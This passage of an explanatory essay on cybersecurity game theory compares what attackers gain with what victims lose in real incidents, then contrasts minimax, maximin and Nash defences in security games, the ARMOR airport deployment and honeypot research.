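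Ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key, produces a much lower ratio. In February 2024 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also called BlackCat, claimed responsibility for an attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that handles transactions between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. According to IBM's *Change Healthcare attack expected to exceed USD 1 billion in costs*, the company plays a central role in 15 billion transactions a year. UnitedHealth shut down its systems, and health providers across the country could not process claims.

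UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million. Andrew Witty, then its chief executive, confirmed the sum to a Senate committee on 1 May 2024, though IBM's article still treated it as unverified. In a written statement reported by HealthLeaders, he said the decision to pay was his. Witty (2024) also told the House of Representatives that criminals had collected more than $1 billion in ransoms in 2023, a record.

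The attack cost UnitedHealth far more than the ransom. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* puts the 2024 cost at $3.09 billion, made up of $2.2 billion in direct response costs and $867 million in business disruption. UnitedHealth took another $799 million charge at the end of 2025, mostly because it no longer expected to recover everything it had lent to struggling providers or was owed by customers. The Stack's *UnitedHealth reports another $800m in ransomware losses two years on* adds this charge to an earlier total of $2.5 billion, not to the $3.09 billion for 2024. The gang received about 0.7 cents for each dollar UnitedHealth lost in 2024, or a little under 0.6 cents with the later charge included. Counting the losses of hospitals and pharmacies would make the ratio smaller still.

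The attacker may not have gained even the $22 million. ALPHV rented its software to *affiliates*, independent criminals who broke into companies and shared the proceeds. Within days of the payment, someone who claimed to be the affiliate behind the Change Healthcare attack complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept the entire ransom and vanished. If that is true, the person who chose the target received none of the ransom. To model that choice, a modeller needs the ransom the affiliate expected, but the records contain only the ransom the victim paid.

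A ratio of 0.7% would do no harm if every ransomware victim paid that share of its losses, but attacks on two American casino companies suggest that victims don't. In the late summer of 2023, hackers broke into Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts within weeks of each other, and security researchers linked both intrusions to a loose group called Scattered Spider. Caesars paid about $15 million, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and told investors that its operations had continued without disruption. MGM refused to pay, so the hackers got no ransom from it even though they disrupted its hotels and slot machines for days, at a cost to the company of about $100 million.

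A ransomware gang wants targets with a high expected payment, which is the chance that the victim pays multiplied by the amount. The victim's losses affect both, since a hospital network that cannot bill anyone is under pressure to pay quickly, but so do its insurance, its backups and its principles. A company with good backups may still spend a fortune restoring its files while the gang gets nothing.

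### Damage, attention and future access

NotPetya also looked like ransomware. On 27 June 2017 it spread through a hijacked update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and demanded $300 in bitcoin for each infected computer. The attackers collected about $10,000. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the identification code on victims' screens was random, so nobody could have used it to work out a decryption key, even for victims who paid. Andy Greenberg of *Wired* reported in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to him.

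The British and American governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denies involvement. If the indictment is right, the ransom demand was a disguise, and the attackers' real payoff was disruption in Ukraine. The day after the attack, the security company ESET estimated that about 80% of infections were there.

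For Ukraine, this attacker is very close to the damage-seeker of the zero-sum game. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, could not have used the same model. It lost up to $300 million, though nothing suggests that the attackers targeted it. NotPetya even infected Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, where the damage presumably counted against the attackers' goal. Whether the attacker is affine therefore depends on who is building the model. A shipping company that ranks its offices by what an outage would cost would put its headquarters first, but in 2017 the malware entered Maersk through the accounting program on one computer in its Odesa office.

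The hackers who called themselves Lapsus$ had more mixed motives. They broke into several well-known companies in 2021 and 2022, often by bribing employees or hijacking their phone numbers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents, reported in 2023 that the group seemed to act at different times for notoriety, money and amusement. Several members were teenagers. In August 2023 a London jury found that two of them had carried out attacks for the group.

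The group's victims appear to have lost much less than Binance. Rockstar Games told the London court that it had spent $5 million recovering from the leak of footage from an unreleased *Grand Theft Auto* game. No total exists for the group's income, and no large company has publicly admitted paying it. Members did steal cryptocurrency from individuals, so some of their activity belongs with the attacks for money.

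Some of the group's other choices make sense only if an audience was part of the reward. It announced its intrusions on the messaging service Telegram, and in March 2022 it let its followers vote on which company's data to publish next. It also ordered the chipmaker Nvidia to remove a limit on how fast its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, which would not have paid the hackers directly. Also in March, it published source code from Microsoft, the original text of programs such as Bing and Cortana. Microsoft replied that it doesn't rely on keeping its code secret and that the leak created no added risk. If Microsoft was right, the attack did the company little harm but brought the hackers worldwide headlines.

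Like the website in the example with one analyst, Microsoft's code ranks far down the defender's list and near the top of the notoriety-seeker's. No constant rate between the defender's losses and the attacker's gains can produce both rankings.

Volt Typhoon is the name Microsoft gave in 2023 to a group of hackers inside American infrastructure networks. In February 2024 US agencies, with partners in other countries, attributed the group to the Chinese government and warned that it was positioning itself to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a crisis or war. The hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. China denies the accusation, and a Chinese government agency blamed a criminal ransomware group.

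One known victim is the electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days. The utility had to remove them and rebuild part of its network, but the power stayed on. Its immediate loss was the cost of the cleanup, and the hackers made no money. A security game that counted only these immediate gains and losses would rank Littleton among the least attractive targets in the country.

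The affine model fails here because the attacker's gain and the utility's loss depend on different things, not because of the delay. Suppose a conflict comes with probability $\pi$, and that shutting down target $i$ would then give the attacker an advantage $G_i$ and cause the utility a loss $H_i$. Before any conflict, access is worth $\pi G_i$ to the attacker, and the utility's expected loss is $\pi H_i$, plus the cost of cleaning up if it finds the intruder. Because $\pi$ multiplies both, the ratio of gain to loss is close to $G_i/H_i$ however unlikely the war is. But $G_i$ depends on things like whether the pipes serve a naval base, while $H_i$ depends on how many customers the utility has and how long repairs take. A small utility next to a port may therefore be a far better target than a large one inland. A national government could use the affine model with more confidence than the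 utility could, because it would count a delayed fleet among its own losses.

### Which attackers share the victim's ranking

| Attack | Victims' loss | Attacker's income | Income per dollar of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, 2026 | About $6.4 billion, less any coins returned | At most $3.6 billion after the freezes | 1 at the theft, then at most 0.56 |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion to $3.9 billion for the parent company | $22 million in ransom | 0.006 to 0.007 |
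| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | About $10,000 in ransom | About 0.000001 |
| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | $5 million at Rockstar; no public total | No public total | Unknown |
| Volt Typhoon, since at least 2019 | The cost of removal so far; no public total | No known income | Close to 0 so far |

The ratios in the last column range from 1 down to one millionth, but no single ratio is evidence against the affine assumption. The assumption still holds where the attacker takes exactly what the victim loses, as a bitcoin thief does, or wants this particular victim to suffer, as the GRU apparently wanted Ukraine to suffer. It fits ransom attacks only loosely, because the criminals earn what the victim is willing to pay, which may differ completely between two victims with equal losses. It fits worst where attackers seek notoriety or strategic position, because the most famous company or the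 best-placed utility may not be the one with the most to lose.

A defender can therefore rank targets wrongly even after identifying a motive that sounds as simple as money. The Binance thieves and the gang that attacked Change Healthcare both wanted money, but the thieves took it straight from the victim's wallets, while the gang's gain depended on one executive's decision whether to pay a ransom. A firm worried about theft can start from its balance sheet. To prepare for extortion, it also needs to know which of its systems it would pay to get back.

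These five attacks were chosen to differ, so they illustrate how the affine assumption fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Attacks that make the news are also unusually large, and the attackers a small firm faces may well be more alike in what they want. Estimating how common each motive is requires collections of ordinary incidents.

### How often investigators find each motive

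Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes one of the largest such collections, the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2025 edition covers 22,052 security incidents, mostly from the year to October 2024, of which 12,195 were confirmed breaches. Money was by far the most common motive, and espionage was behind 17% of the breaches. That share had risen sharply, which Verizon attributed partly to a change in the organisations that supply its data. In Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for the same year, at least 52% of attacks with a known motive were driven by extortion or ransomware, and 4% by espionage alone.

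By contrast, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, classed nearly 80% of almost 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 as hacktivism, meaning attacks for a political cause. Most were attempts to swamp a website with traffic, and only about 2% of the hacktivists' attacks disrupted a service. Verizon's headline percentages leave out nearly all of this activity because they describe breaches, in which somebody obtained data. A town council worried about its website and a bank worried about its customers' records would therefore need different statistics. Both sets can help a defender guess an attacker's motive, but neither includes what the attackers earned or what the victims lost, so they give no ratio of gain to loss.

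The motives are also less certain than the percentages make them look, because attackers rarely explain themselves. Investigators infer the motive from what the attacker did and who the attacker seems to be. Verizon's classification scheme includes money, espionage, ideology, grudges and fun, and an investigator who finds a ransom note will naturally choose money. That would have been the obvious but wrong label for NotPetya on the afternoon of 27 June 2017. An investigator who recognises a government's hackers may be just as quick to choose espionage, yet Verizon found a financial motive in about 28% of the incidents involving state-sponsored groups.

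North Korea's attacks show that an attacker's identity is an unreliable clue to what they want. According to CISA's *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*, the US government blames North Korean state hackers for the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which they stole confidential data, threatened employees and damaged thousands of computers. The US government describes the attack as retaliation for *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. Twelve years later, North Korean state hackers targeted Binance for its cryptocurrency. A company that learns these hackers are interested in its network still has to work out whether they want its money or its private emails.

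## A three-target game: blocking the attacker's gain or capping one's own loss

A company that cannot tell whether intruders want its money or its emails can still plan a defence. It can guess at the attacker's values and play minimax, which minimises the attacker's best possible payoff, or ignore them and play maximin, which maximises its own worst-case payoff. The two defences coincide in a zero-sum game, but Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which they differ.

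One guard protects three targets but can stand at only one at a time. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an unguarded target and 0 for attacking the guarded one, so all three targets are worth the same to the attacker. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, perhaps because an intruder caught at the third would lead the police to more accomplices. The defender gets 0 if an attack succeeds at any target.

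### Dividing one guard among three targets

Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the probabilities that each of the three targets is covered. They add up to 1 because there is one guard. An attack on target $i$ is worth $1 - c_i$ on average to the attacker, who therefore attacks wherever coverage is lowest. To minimize the attacker's gain, the defender must make the lowest of the three probabilities as high as possible, which requires setting all three to 1/3. The attacker then gains 2/3 on average at every target. This calculation doesn't use the defender's own values of 1, 2 and 3.

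The maximin strategy uses only the defender's numbers. An attack on target $i$ earns the defender $i\,c_i$ on average, and the defender wants the lowest of $c_1$, $2c_2$ and $3c_3$ to be as high as possible. While one of them is lower than the others, the defender can raise it by moving some of the guard's time there. At the best plan all three therefore equal the same number $v$, so the coverage is $v$, $v/2$ and $v/3$, and

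$$v\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 1$$

This gives $v = 6/11$ and a coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

| Plan | Coverage of the three targets | Defender's average, attack on the first | Attack on the second | Attack on the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Minimax with a tilt | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Maximin | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

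The maximin plan keeps the guard longest at the target where a catch is worth least, because the guard has to be there more often to earn the same average. Most firms count losses rather than arrests, and for them the plan puts the guard more often where a hit does more damage. If the defender lost 1, 2 or 3 when an unguarded target was hit and nothing when a guarded one was hit, the maximin plan would leave the first target unguarded and split the guard's time 40% to 60% between the other two, for an average loss of at most 1.2. The minimax plan would still give each target a third of the guard's time, because the attacker's payoffs have not changed, and the defender would lose 2 on average from an attack on the third target.

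The tilted plan in the table shows how well the minimax approach can work for a defender who has read the attacker correctly. When coverage is exactly equal, the attacker has no reason to prefer any target. If the defender takes a little of the guard's time away from the third target, it becomes worth 0.68 to the attacker, against 0.66 for the others, and an attacker who watches the guard will choose it. The defender most wants the attack to happen there, and earns 0.96 when it does. A smaller tilt brings this as close to 1 as the defender likes.

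The guess can also be wrong. Suppose the attacker values the first target twice as much as each of the others. Under the tilted plan, attacking the first target is worth 1.32 to this attacker and attacking the third only 0.68, so the attacker chooses the first and the defender gets 0.34. The defender would have got 0.55 under the maximin plan. A defender who knew about this preference would cover the targets with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and get about 0.6, only slightly more than under maximin. Some wrong guesses do no harm, and the defender still gets 0.68 if the attacker unexpectedly favours the second target.

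A correct guess about the attacker raises the defender's average from 0.55 to almost 1, and the worst wrong guess lowers it to about 0.33. The small firm's zero-sum game, with payoffs based on its own losses, was also a maximin calculation. A firm that instead uses estimates of what its attackers want gives up the guarantee to do better against the attackers it expects.

### Why the equilibrium defence follows the attacker's values

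In this game's Nash equilibrium, the defender gives each target a third of the coverage. With a single attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax strategies, the ones that would be optimal in a zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs. They don't depend on the defender's own payoffs, so the coverage would still be a third each if a catch at the third target were worth 300 to the defender instead of 3.

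Korzhyk and colleagues prove this by comparing the original game with its zero-sum twin. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the attacker chooses target $i$, $\Delta^D_i$ the amount that guarding the target is worth to the defender when an attack comes there, and $\Delta^A_i$ the amount that guarding it takes from the attacker. Moving a sliver $\varepsilon$ of the guard's time from target $j$ to target $i$ changes the defender's average by $\varepsilon(a_i\Delta^D_i - a_j\Delta^D_j)$. In the twin game the same move is worth $\varepsilon(a_i\Delta^A_i - a_j\Delta^A_j)$. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore adjust the attack probabilities:

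$$\hat a_i = \lambda\, a_i\, \frac{\Delta^D_i}{\Delta^A_i}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The defender then has the same incentives in the twin game as in the original. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, and the adjustment never adds or removes a target from the list the attacker might choose, so the attacker is content too. A defence that belongs to an equilibrium in one game therefore belongs to one in the other, and in a zero-sum game the equilibrium defences are the minimax ones.

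In the three-target game, the defender will spread the guard evenly only if guarding each target gives the same average payoff, which requires $a_1 = 2a_2 = 3a_3$. These are the equations of the maximin plan with the attacker's probabilities in place of the guard's, so the attacker goes to the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the defender's average payoff is 6/11. A defender who cannot count on the attacker observing the guard therefore gets the same average payoff from the Nash equilibrium as the maximin plan guarantees. The equilibrium payoff also depends on the attacker playing an equilibrium strategy. If the attacker always went to the first target, the defender's average would fall to 1/3.

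The defender's payoff may even differ between equilibria. In another example, with two targets, the equilibrium defence always covers the first. The defender earns 1 in an equilibrium where the attacker always attacks that target, and 2/3 in another where the attacker does so two times in three. The attacker earns the same in both, because the minimax defence controls the attacker's gain.

The Nash defence therefore isn't the best reply to every attacker, although Fielder and colleagues concluded in 2014 that it was optimal whatever the attacker did. Against an attacker who always hits the first target in the three-target game, it yields 1/3, while the maximin plan yields 6/11 and always guarding that target yields 1. One step of the 2014 proof treats $\Delta^D_i/\Delta^A_i$ as the same at every target, but in this game the ratios are 1, 2 and 3.

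The guarantee that a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy is similarly limited because it assumes the defender has the attacker's payoffs right.

### Paired flights and simultaneous attacks

The same guarantee requires that a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any part of it alone. An air marshal who flies out has to fly home, so one marshal protects a pair of flights and cannot easily protect just one of them. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard, who can cover either the first two or the last two. The attacker is interested only in the first two. The defender does well if the first target is attacked (9, or 10 if guarded) and badly if the second is attacked (−3, or −2 if guarded).

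If the guard is on the first pair with probability $x$, the first target is worth $5 - 3x$ to the attacker and the second $4 - x$. The first is at least as attractive as long as $x$ is no more than one-half. A defender who commits to a plan in advance therefore covers the first pair only half the time, so that the attacker chooses the first target, and earns 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody will attack, so the guard is always on the first pair. The attacker then prefers the second target, and the defender gets −2.

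Nash strategies are still minimax strategies here, but the Stackelberg coverage is no longer guaranteed to be a Nash coverage, so the defender has to know whether the attacker can observe the coverage. This mismatch would disappear if a guard could cover the second target alone. It also seems to be uncommon. In sets of 1,000 random games with ten targets, Korzhyk and colleagues found it in fewer than 6% of games with a single attack, and in none once the guards had many schedules to choose from.

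Simultaneous attacks are a bigger problem for the theory. In one game, the defender has one guard and the attacker hits two of three targets. If the attacker hits the first target, the defender loses 11 when it is unguarded and 10 when it is guarded, so a guard there barely helps. If the attacker hits either of the other targets, the defender loses 3 when it is unguarded and nothing when it is guarded. The attacker gains 3 from the first target and 2 from each of the others when they are unguarded, but only 1 from the first and nothing from the others when they are guarded.

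A defender who commits first covers the first target two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks to the other two targets, and loses 5 on average. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker always hits the first target, but the defender leaves it uncovered because the guard can do more good elsewhere, and loses 12.5. This Nash defence isn't a minimax strategy, since the attacker gains 4 against it and only 3.33 against the committed one.

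In this example, a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching should still commit. If the attacker plays the Nash strategy without seeing the coverage, the committed plan loses about 12.8 instead of 12.5, but if the attacker is watching, it loses 7.5 less than the Nash plan. Korzhyk and colleagues give no general rule for such cases, and they found that the Nash and Stackelberg defences differ in many of their random games with two or three attacks. The better choice may also be hard to compute. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, gives an algorithm that finds a Nash defence against several attacks, with a running time that grows manageably with the size of the game. It also proves that finding a Stackelberg defence is NP-hard, so no fast method for large games is known or expected.

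### Where ARMOR's numbers came from

ARMOR, the program that places checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport, uses the minimax side of this trade-off, since its designers estimated what attackers want. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the airport police began trials of it for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. The police had previously opened each checkpoint every other day, a pattern an attacker could learn in a week.

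The game behind ARMOR is general-sum because an attacker the police catch may still benefit from the publicity. Each kind of attacker, such as a smuggler or a terrorist, has a separate table of payoffs, and the police assign a probability to each kind. Attackers can also decide not to attack. Pita and colleagues tested their algorithm with up to four kinds of attacker, the number the airport police had asked for.

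Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues report in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that security experts supplied the payoffs for both attacker and defender. For the airport, the experts wrote formulas that turn conditions such as the number of passengers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would get into a payoff for each target. The formulas are secret. ARMOR therefore treats the attacker's values as separate from the defender's, but people on the defender's side estimated both.

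Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's plans with a uniform plan, which gave every option the same probability. With one checkpoint to place and a 10% chance that the attacker was the first of two types, ARMOR's plan scored −1.72 and the uniform plan −2.11. On a Friday, three dog teams that followed ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37, while six teams assigned evenly at random scored −1.47. But the scores come from the same payoff tables that ARMOR used to make its plans, so they show that weighting the targets beats ignoring the weights, provided the weights are right. If the experts misjudged which terminal a terrorist would most like to hit, the plan and its score would both be wrong.

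Another test varied the probabilities of the two kinds of attacker. ARMOR's plan hardly changed while each probability stayed between 10% and 90%. This is reassuring because the police can only guess these probabilities, but the test didn't vary the payoffs. An attacker whose preferences weren't in any payoff table could still surprise the police. The police also made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues point out that this wasn't a controlled experiment, so the arrests can't show that the schedule was responsible.

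### The case for planning against the worst

Rass (2017), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)*, argues for the maximin approach. The method is intended for organisations such as utility companies, which face many possible opponents and have little idea what each one wants. Rass merges them into a single adversary and assumes a zero-sum game. He concedes that this may be unrealistic but argues that it gives a valid worst case, so that "reality can only look better than predicted".

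Rass also argues, on practical grounds, that a zero-sum game requires the analyst to ask only the defender how bad each outcome would be. He would ask staff and outside experts separately and anonymously, so that nobody has to contradict a superior in a meeting, and keep all their answers instead of an agreed average. A water company can do this, but it has no comparable way to find out how much a foreign intelligence service values access to its pumps.

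The guarantee covers only the defender's own average losses, and it depends on how accurately the defender has listed and valued the possible attacks. The defender may also do no better than the guaranteed average. In the three-target game, the maximin plan earns 0.55 against every attacker, even a harmless or predictable one.

Rass also says that the aim is to make attacks uneconomic, and a defence based on the defender's own losses may not do that. The maximin plan lets an attacker who values the targets equally earn 9/11 at the third target, while the minimax plan would hold this attacker to 2/3. If mounting an attack cost 0.75, only the minimax plan would deter it, so a defender who wants to deter attackers needs to know what attackers stand to gain.

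### What pessimism costs

A defender can also be pessimistic about what the attacker knows. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested this in a simulated network of 50 computers. The attacker is a ransomware criminal who wins by taking over more than 80% of the machines. The defender can scan for intruders, make a machine harder to break into or restore it to a clean state, but each action carries a penalty and some alarms are false. Both players are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards.

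The researchers trained one defender against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, and another against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. Training lasted 3,000 rounds. They then ran 500 test rounds in which the defenders faced both kinds of attacker and a scripted one that neither defender had seen in training.

The defender trained against the less informed attacker did better on average across the tests, though each defender did relatively well in the conditions it had trained for. Both coped well with the scripted attacker. The defender trained against the more informed attacker used 41.9% of its actions to restore machines, the most expensive option, compared with 33.4% for the other defender. It used 54.9% of its actions to make machines harder to break into, counting both ways of doing so, compared with 62.0% for the other.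 Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating an attacker's knowledge makes a defender overreact to false alarms.

Part of this disadvantage comes from how the programs learned. The all-seeing attacker soon found ways to win, and the defender facing it settled for limiting its losses instead of looking for a way to remove the intruder. With longer training, up to 10,000 rounds, the defender did even worse in the tests. A true maximin strategy has a worst case at least as good as any other strategy's, so a defender that had found one would have been hurt by its caution only against weaker attackers. The experiment is therefore good evidence about training defenders against an overpowering opponent, but weaker evidence against worst-case planning itself.

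It also keeps the attacker's values fixed. Both attackers want to take over as many computers as possible and differ only in how well they can do so. The loss from being pessimistic about the attacker's values is easier to see in the three-target game. There, a defender who plays maximin earns 0.55 instead of nearly 1 if the attacker actually values the targets equally.

Much of that loss is avoidable. Suppose the guard covers the first target half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The defender then earns at least 0.5 wherever the attack falls, only 0.05 less than the maximin guarantee. An attacker who values the targets equally is indifferent between the second and the third, so shifting a little coverage from the third to the second leads him to attack the third, where the defender earns almost 0.75.

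The best plan depends on how much the defender trusts the guess about the attacker, which can be expressed by giving each possible attacker a probability. Suppose the attacker either values the targets equally or hits whichever one is worst for the defender. If the probability that the attacker values them equally is below about 18%, the maximin plan is best. Between 18% and 40%, the half-and-quarters plan is best. Above 40%, the tilted minimax plan is best, despite the risk of earning only about a third.

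## Giving attackers payoffs of their own: one network, several motives

To plan against a particular attacker, as the tilted minimax plan does, a defender has to write down what that attacker gains from each outcome. *Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002; journal version 2005) does this for a small computer network. The network has a public web server facing the internet, with a private file server and a workstation behind it. The attacker can deface the home page, flood the internal network until nobody can work (a *denial of service*), or steal data from one of the private machines.

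Lye and Wing use a *stochastic game*, in which the network moves from one state to another depending on chance and on what both players do. A state records which programs each machine runs, whether an intruder controls a user account, whether anyone has stolen or corrupted data, and how much traffic the connections carry. There are about four billion possible states, of which Lye and Wing use the 18 that matter to their three attacks.

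The attacker first tries to take over the program that serves web pages, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working. Once in control, the attacker can deface the site and leave, or stay and install a *sniffer*, a program that records passwords as they cross the network. With those passwords, the attacker has a 90% chance of taking over the file server or the workstation, and can then copy the data. The administrator can restart programs, remove hijacked accounts and viruses, restore the site or install a sniffer detector. In some states, though, the administrator sees nothing wrong and can do nothing.

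Each player has a separate reward function, but both are measured in minutes of the administrator's time, because Lye and Wing define most of the attacker's reward as the effort needed to repair the damage.

| Attacker's step | Attacker's reward (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Attack the web server program | 10 |
| Install a sniffer | 10 |
| Start the flooding virus | 30 |
| Crack the master password of a private machine | 50 |
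| Shut down the network from that machine | 60 |
| Deface the website and leave | 99 |
| Capture the data | 999 |

The network manager of a university department supplied repair times, such as 10 or 15 minutes to restart a crashed service. Nobody can undo a theft, so Lye and Wing chose 999 to mark it as very serious. They set the probabilities of moving between states by intuition. They note that a company can lose its reputation and its customers' confidence when its site is defaced, but they leave this out because it is hard to measure.

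### A general-sum game that is almost zero-sum

The game is general-sum because some steps hurt the administrator more or less than they benefit the attacker. In 15 of the 18 states, the attacker's expected future gain is within about 7% of the administrator's expected future loss. The gap is wider just after a theft, when the attacker expects to gain 94 and the administrator to lose 74, and when the administrator has put a detector on a web server that holds a sniffer, when the figures are 148 and 185. Lye and Wing preferred a general-sum game because it might have several equilibria, each showing the administrator another way an attacker could behave, rather than because of the attacker's motives, but they found only one equilibrium.

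In that equilibrium, an attacker who has just taken over the web server program defaces the site 33% of the time, installs a sniffer 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The administrator installs a detector 19% of the time and evicts the intruder 67% of the time by removing the hijacked account and restarting the program. Lye and Wing drop the option of doing nothing, though it is the attacker's most common choice, and rescale the rest. The attacker then defaces the site 77% of the time and the administrator evicts the intruder 78% of the time (they print 88%, an arithmetic error). They explain that an attacker who stays for the data risks discovery, and so does more damage on average by defacing the site and leaving. The administrator should therefore evict the intruder at once instead of watching.

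The advice also depends on the payoffs of 99 and 999. An attacker who wanted an audience, as Lapsus$ sometimes did, might get the larger payoff from the website. If the two payoffs were swapped, the attacker would deface the site at once, and a hijacked file server would no longer be one of the two most dangerous states for the administrator. One of the university's network managers told Lye and Wing that the results were useful, but a manager can judge repair times better than what an attacker wants.

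### Damage or entry

Isolating the effect of motive requires two attackers who face the same network and differ only in what they want. Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy, in *Efficient Network Protection Games Against Multiple Types of Strategic Attackers*, compare one who wants to do as much damage as possible with one who only wants to get in. The network has several units, which could be servers or radio channels. The defender puts a share $x_i$ of the available protection on unit $i$, and the attacker puts a share $y_i$ of the attack there. The defender's payoff is

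$$u_D = -\sum_i (1 - d_i x_i)\, y_i\, C_i - \sum_i g_i x_i$$

where $C_i$ is the unit's value, $d_i$ is how well protection works there and $g_i$ is what it costs. The damage-seeker's payoff is the first sum without its minus sign. The infiltrator's payoff is the same except that one constant replaces every $C_i$, because all units are equally good to someone who only wants to be inside. The defender's own payoff is identical in both games.

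*Incorporating attack-type uncertainty into network protection*, a 2014 paper by Garnaev, Baykal-Gürsoy and Poor, models the same two attackers but leaves out the cost of defence. Its abstract gives the theft of credit card numbers as an example of maximal damage, so it does not distinguish a thief from a vandal.

Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy's later paper *Cost-Efficient Network Protection Games Against Uncertain Types of Cyber-Attackers* has a five-node example. The formulas give the following equilibrium defences when protection costs a tenth of the listed prices.

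| Node | Value | How well protection works | Share of protection against the damage-seeker | Share against the infiltrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 70% | 38% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 40% | 46% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 50% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 60% | 0% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 45% | 0% | 23% |

Against the damage-seeker, the defender protects the three most valuable nodes so that an attack on any of them does the same average damage, 0.367. The second node gets more protection than the first because protection works less well there. The other two need none because even an unopposed attack on them does less than 0.367 damage. Against the infiltrator, the defender protects every node, giving the most protection to those where it works worst, so that the attacker has the same 90% chance of getting in at each.

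The attacker's motive also affects how the defender responds when protection becomes more expensive. At 30% of the listed prices, the defence against the damage-seeker is unchanged, but the defender stops protecting anything against the infiltrator. Protecting a node is worthwhile only if the attacker goes there with a probability of more than $g_i/(d_i C_i)$. An infiltrator doesn't mind which node is hit, so once the five thresholds add up to more than 1, at about 24% of the listed prices, it can spread its attacks so thinly that no node reaches its threshold. The damage-seeker has no interest in the two cheapest nodes, and the thresholds of the other three add up to 1 only at about 41%. Above that price the defender reduces protection gradually, and at the full listed prices still gives the first node about 14% of the available protection.

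Mistaking a damage-seeker for an infiltrator hurts the defender much more than the reverse mistake. Suppose protection again costs a tenth of the listed prices, and ignore that small cost when comparing outcomes. If the defender prepares for an infiltrator and meets a damage-seeker, the attack falls on the first node and does 0.449 of damage on average instead of 0.367, or 22% more. If the defender prepares for a damage-seeker and meets an infiltrator, the attacker gets into the fourth or fifth node without resistance, but does at most 0.35 of damage. That is almost the same as the average equilibrium damage of 0.348 under the defence designed for an infiltrator.

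The plan for the damage-seeker does well because it is also the maximin plan, which limits the average loss to 0.367. But if an intruder can reach the first node from the fifth, the fifth is worth more than 0.30 to the defender, and the plan leaves it unprotected.

### Curiosity, winning and prestige

An infiltrator's wish to get in could cover many feelings, and Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021), in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, tried to separate them. They studied what people do after breaking into a computer, using *honeypots*, decoy machines whose only purpose is to attract attackers. They write the attacker's expected payoff as

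$$p(V)V + p(W)W + p(S)S + p(P)P - p(C)C$$

Here $V$ is the value of the information or access, $W$ is the satisfaction of beating the defender, $S$ is the pleasure of exploring and of the contest, $P$ is prestige among other hackers, and $C$ is the cost in time and resources. Each is multiplied by its probability. A decoy has no valuable data and nobody to beat, so the $V$ and $W$ terms are zero, but a curious visitor may still enjoy looking around.

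Schneider and colleagues approximated each term with a whole number and solved the game. The attacker thinks there is a one in ten chance that the machine is a decoy, and in equilibrium always attacks. A real defender always blocks the attacker's commands, while the owner of a decoy is equally likely to carry out a command, block it with an error message or reply with an insult. The insults were there because an angry human might reveal something.

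They then set up three decoys on rented servers in late 2018. One followed the equilibrium, another used the mixture of responses that an earlier self-adjusting decoy had learned, and the third always carried out the attacker's commands. Schneider and colleagues leaked working passwords on public text-sharing sites and waited for strangers to use them. They chose strong passwords and limited failed logins to keep out automated attacks. They recorded 14 sessions on the equilibrium decoy, 67 on the second and 149 on the third.

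The equilibrium decoy was the worst at holding visitors' attention, with a median session of about 2 minutes, compared with almost 3 for the second decoy and almost 4 for the obedient one. Visitors typed more than 200 commands in 2 of the 14 sessions on the equilibrium decoy, 11 of the 67 on the second and only 3 of the 149 on the obedient one. These high counts may not reflect deeper involvement, because most people whose commands failed just typed them again. Schneider and colleagues found no session in which blocking or insulting a visitor produced useful information. Saving copies of whatever visitors downloaded was more informative.

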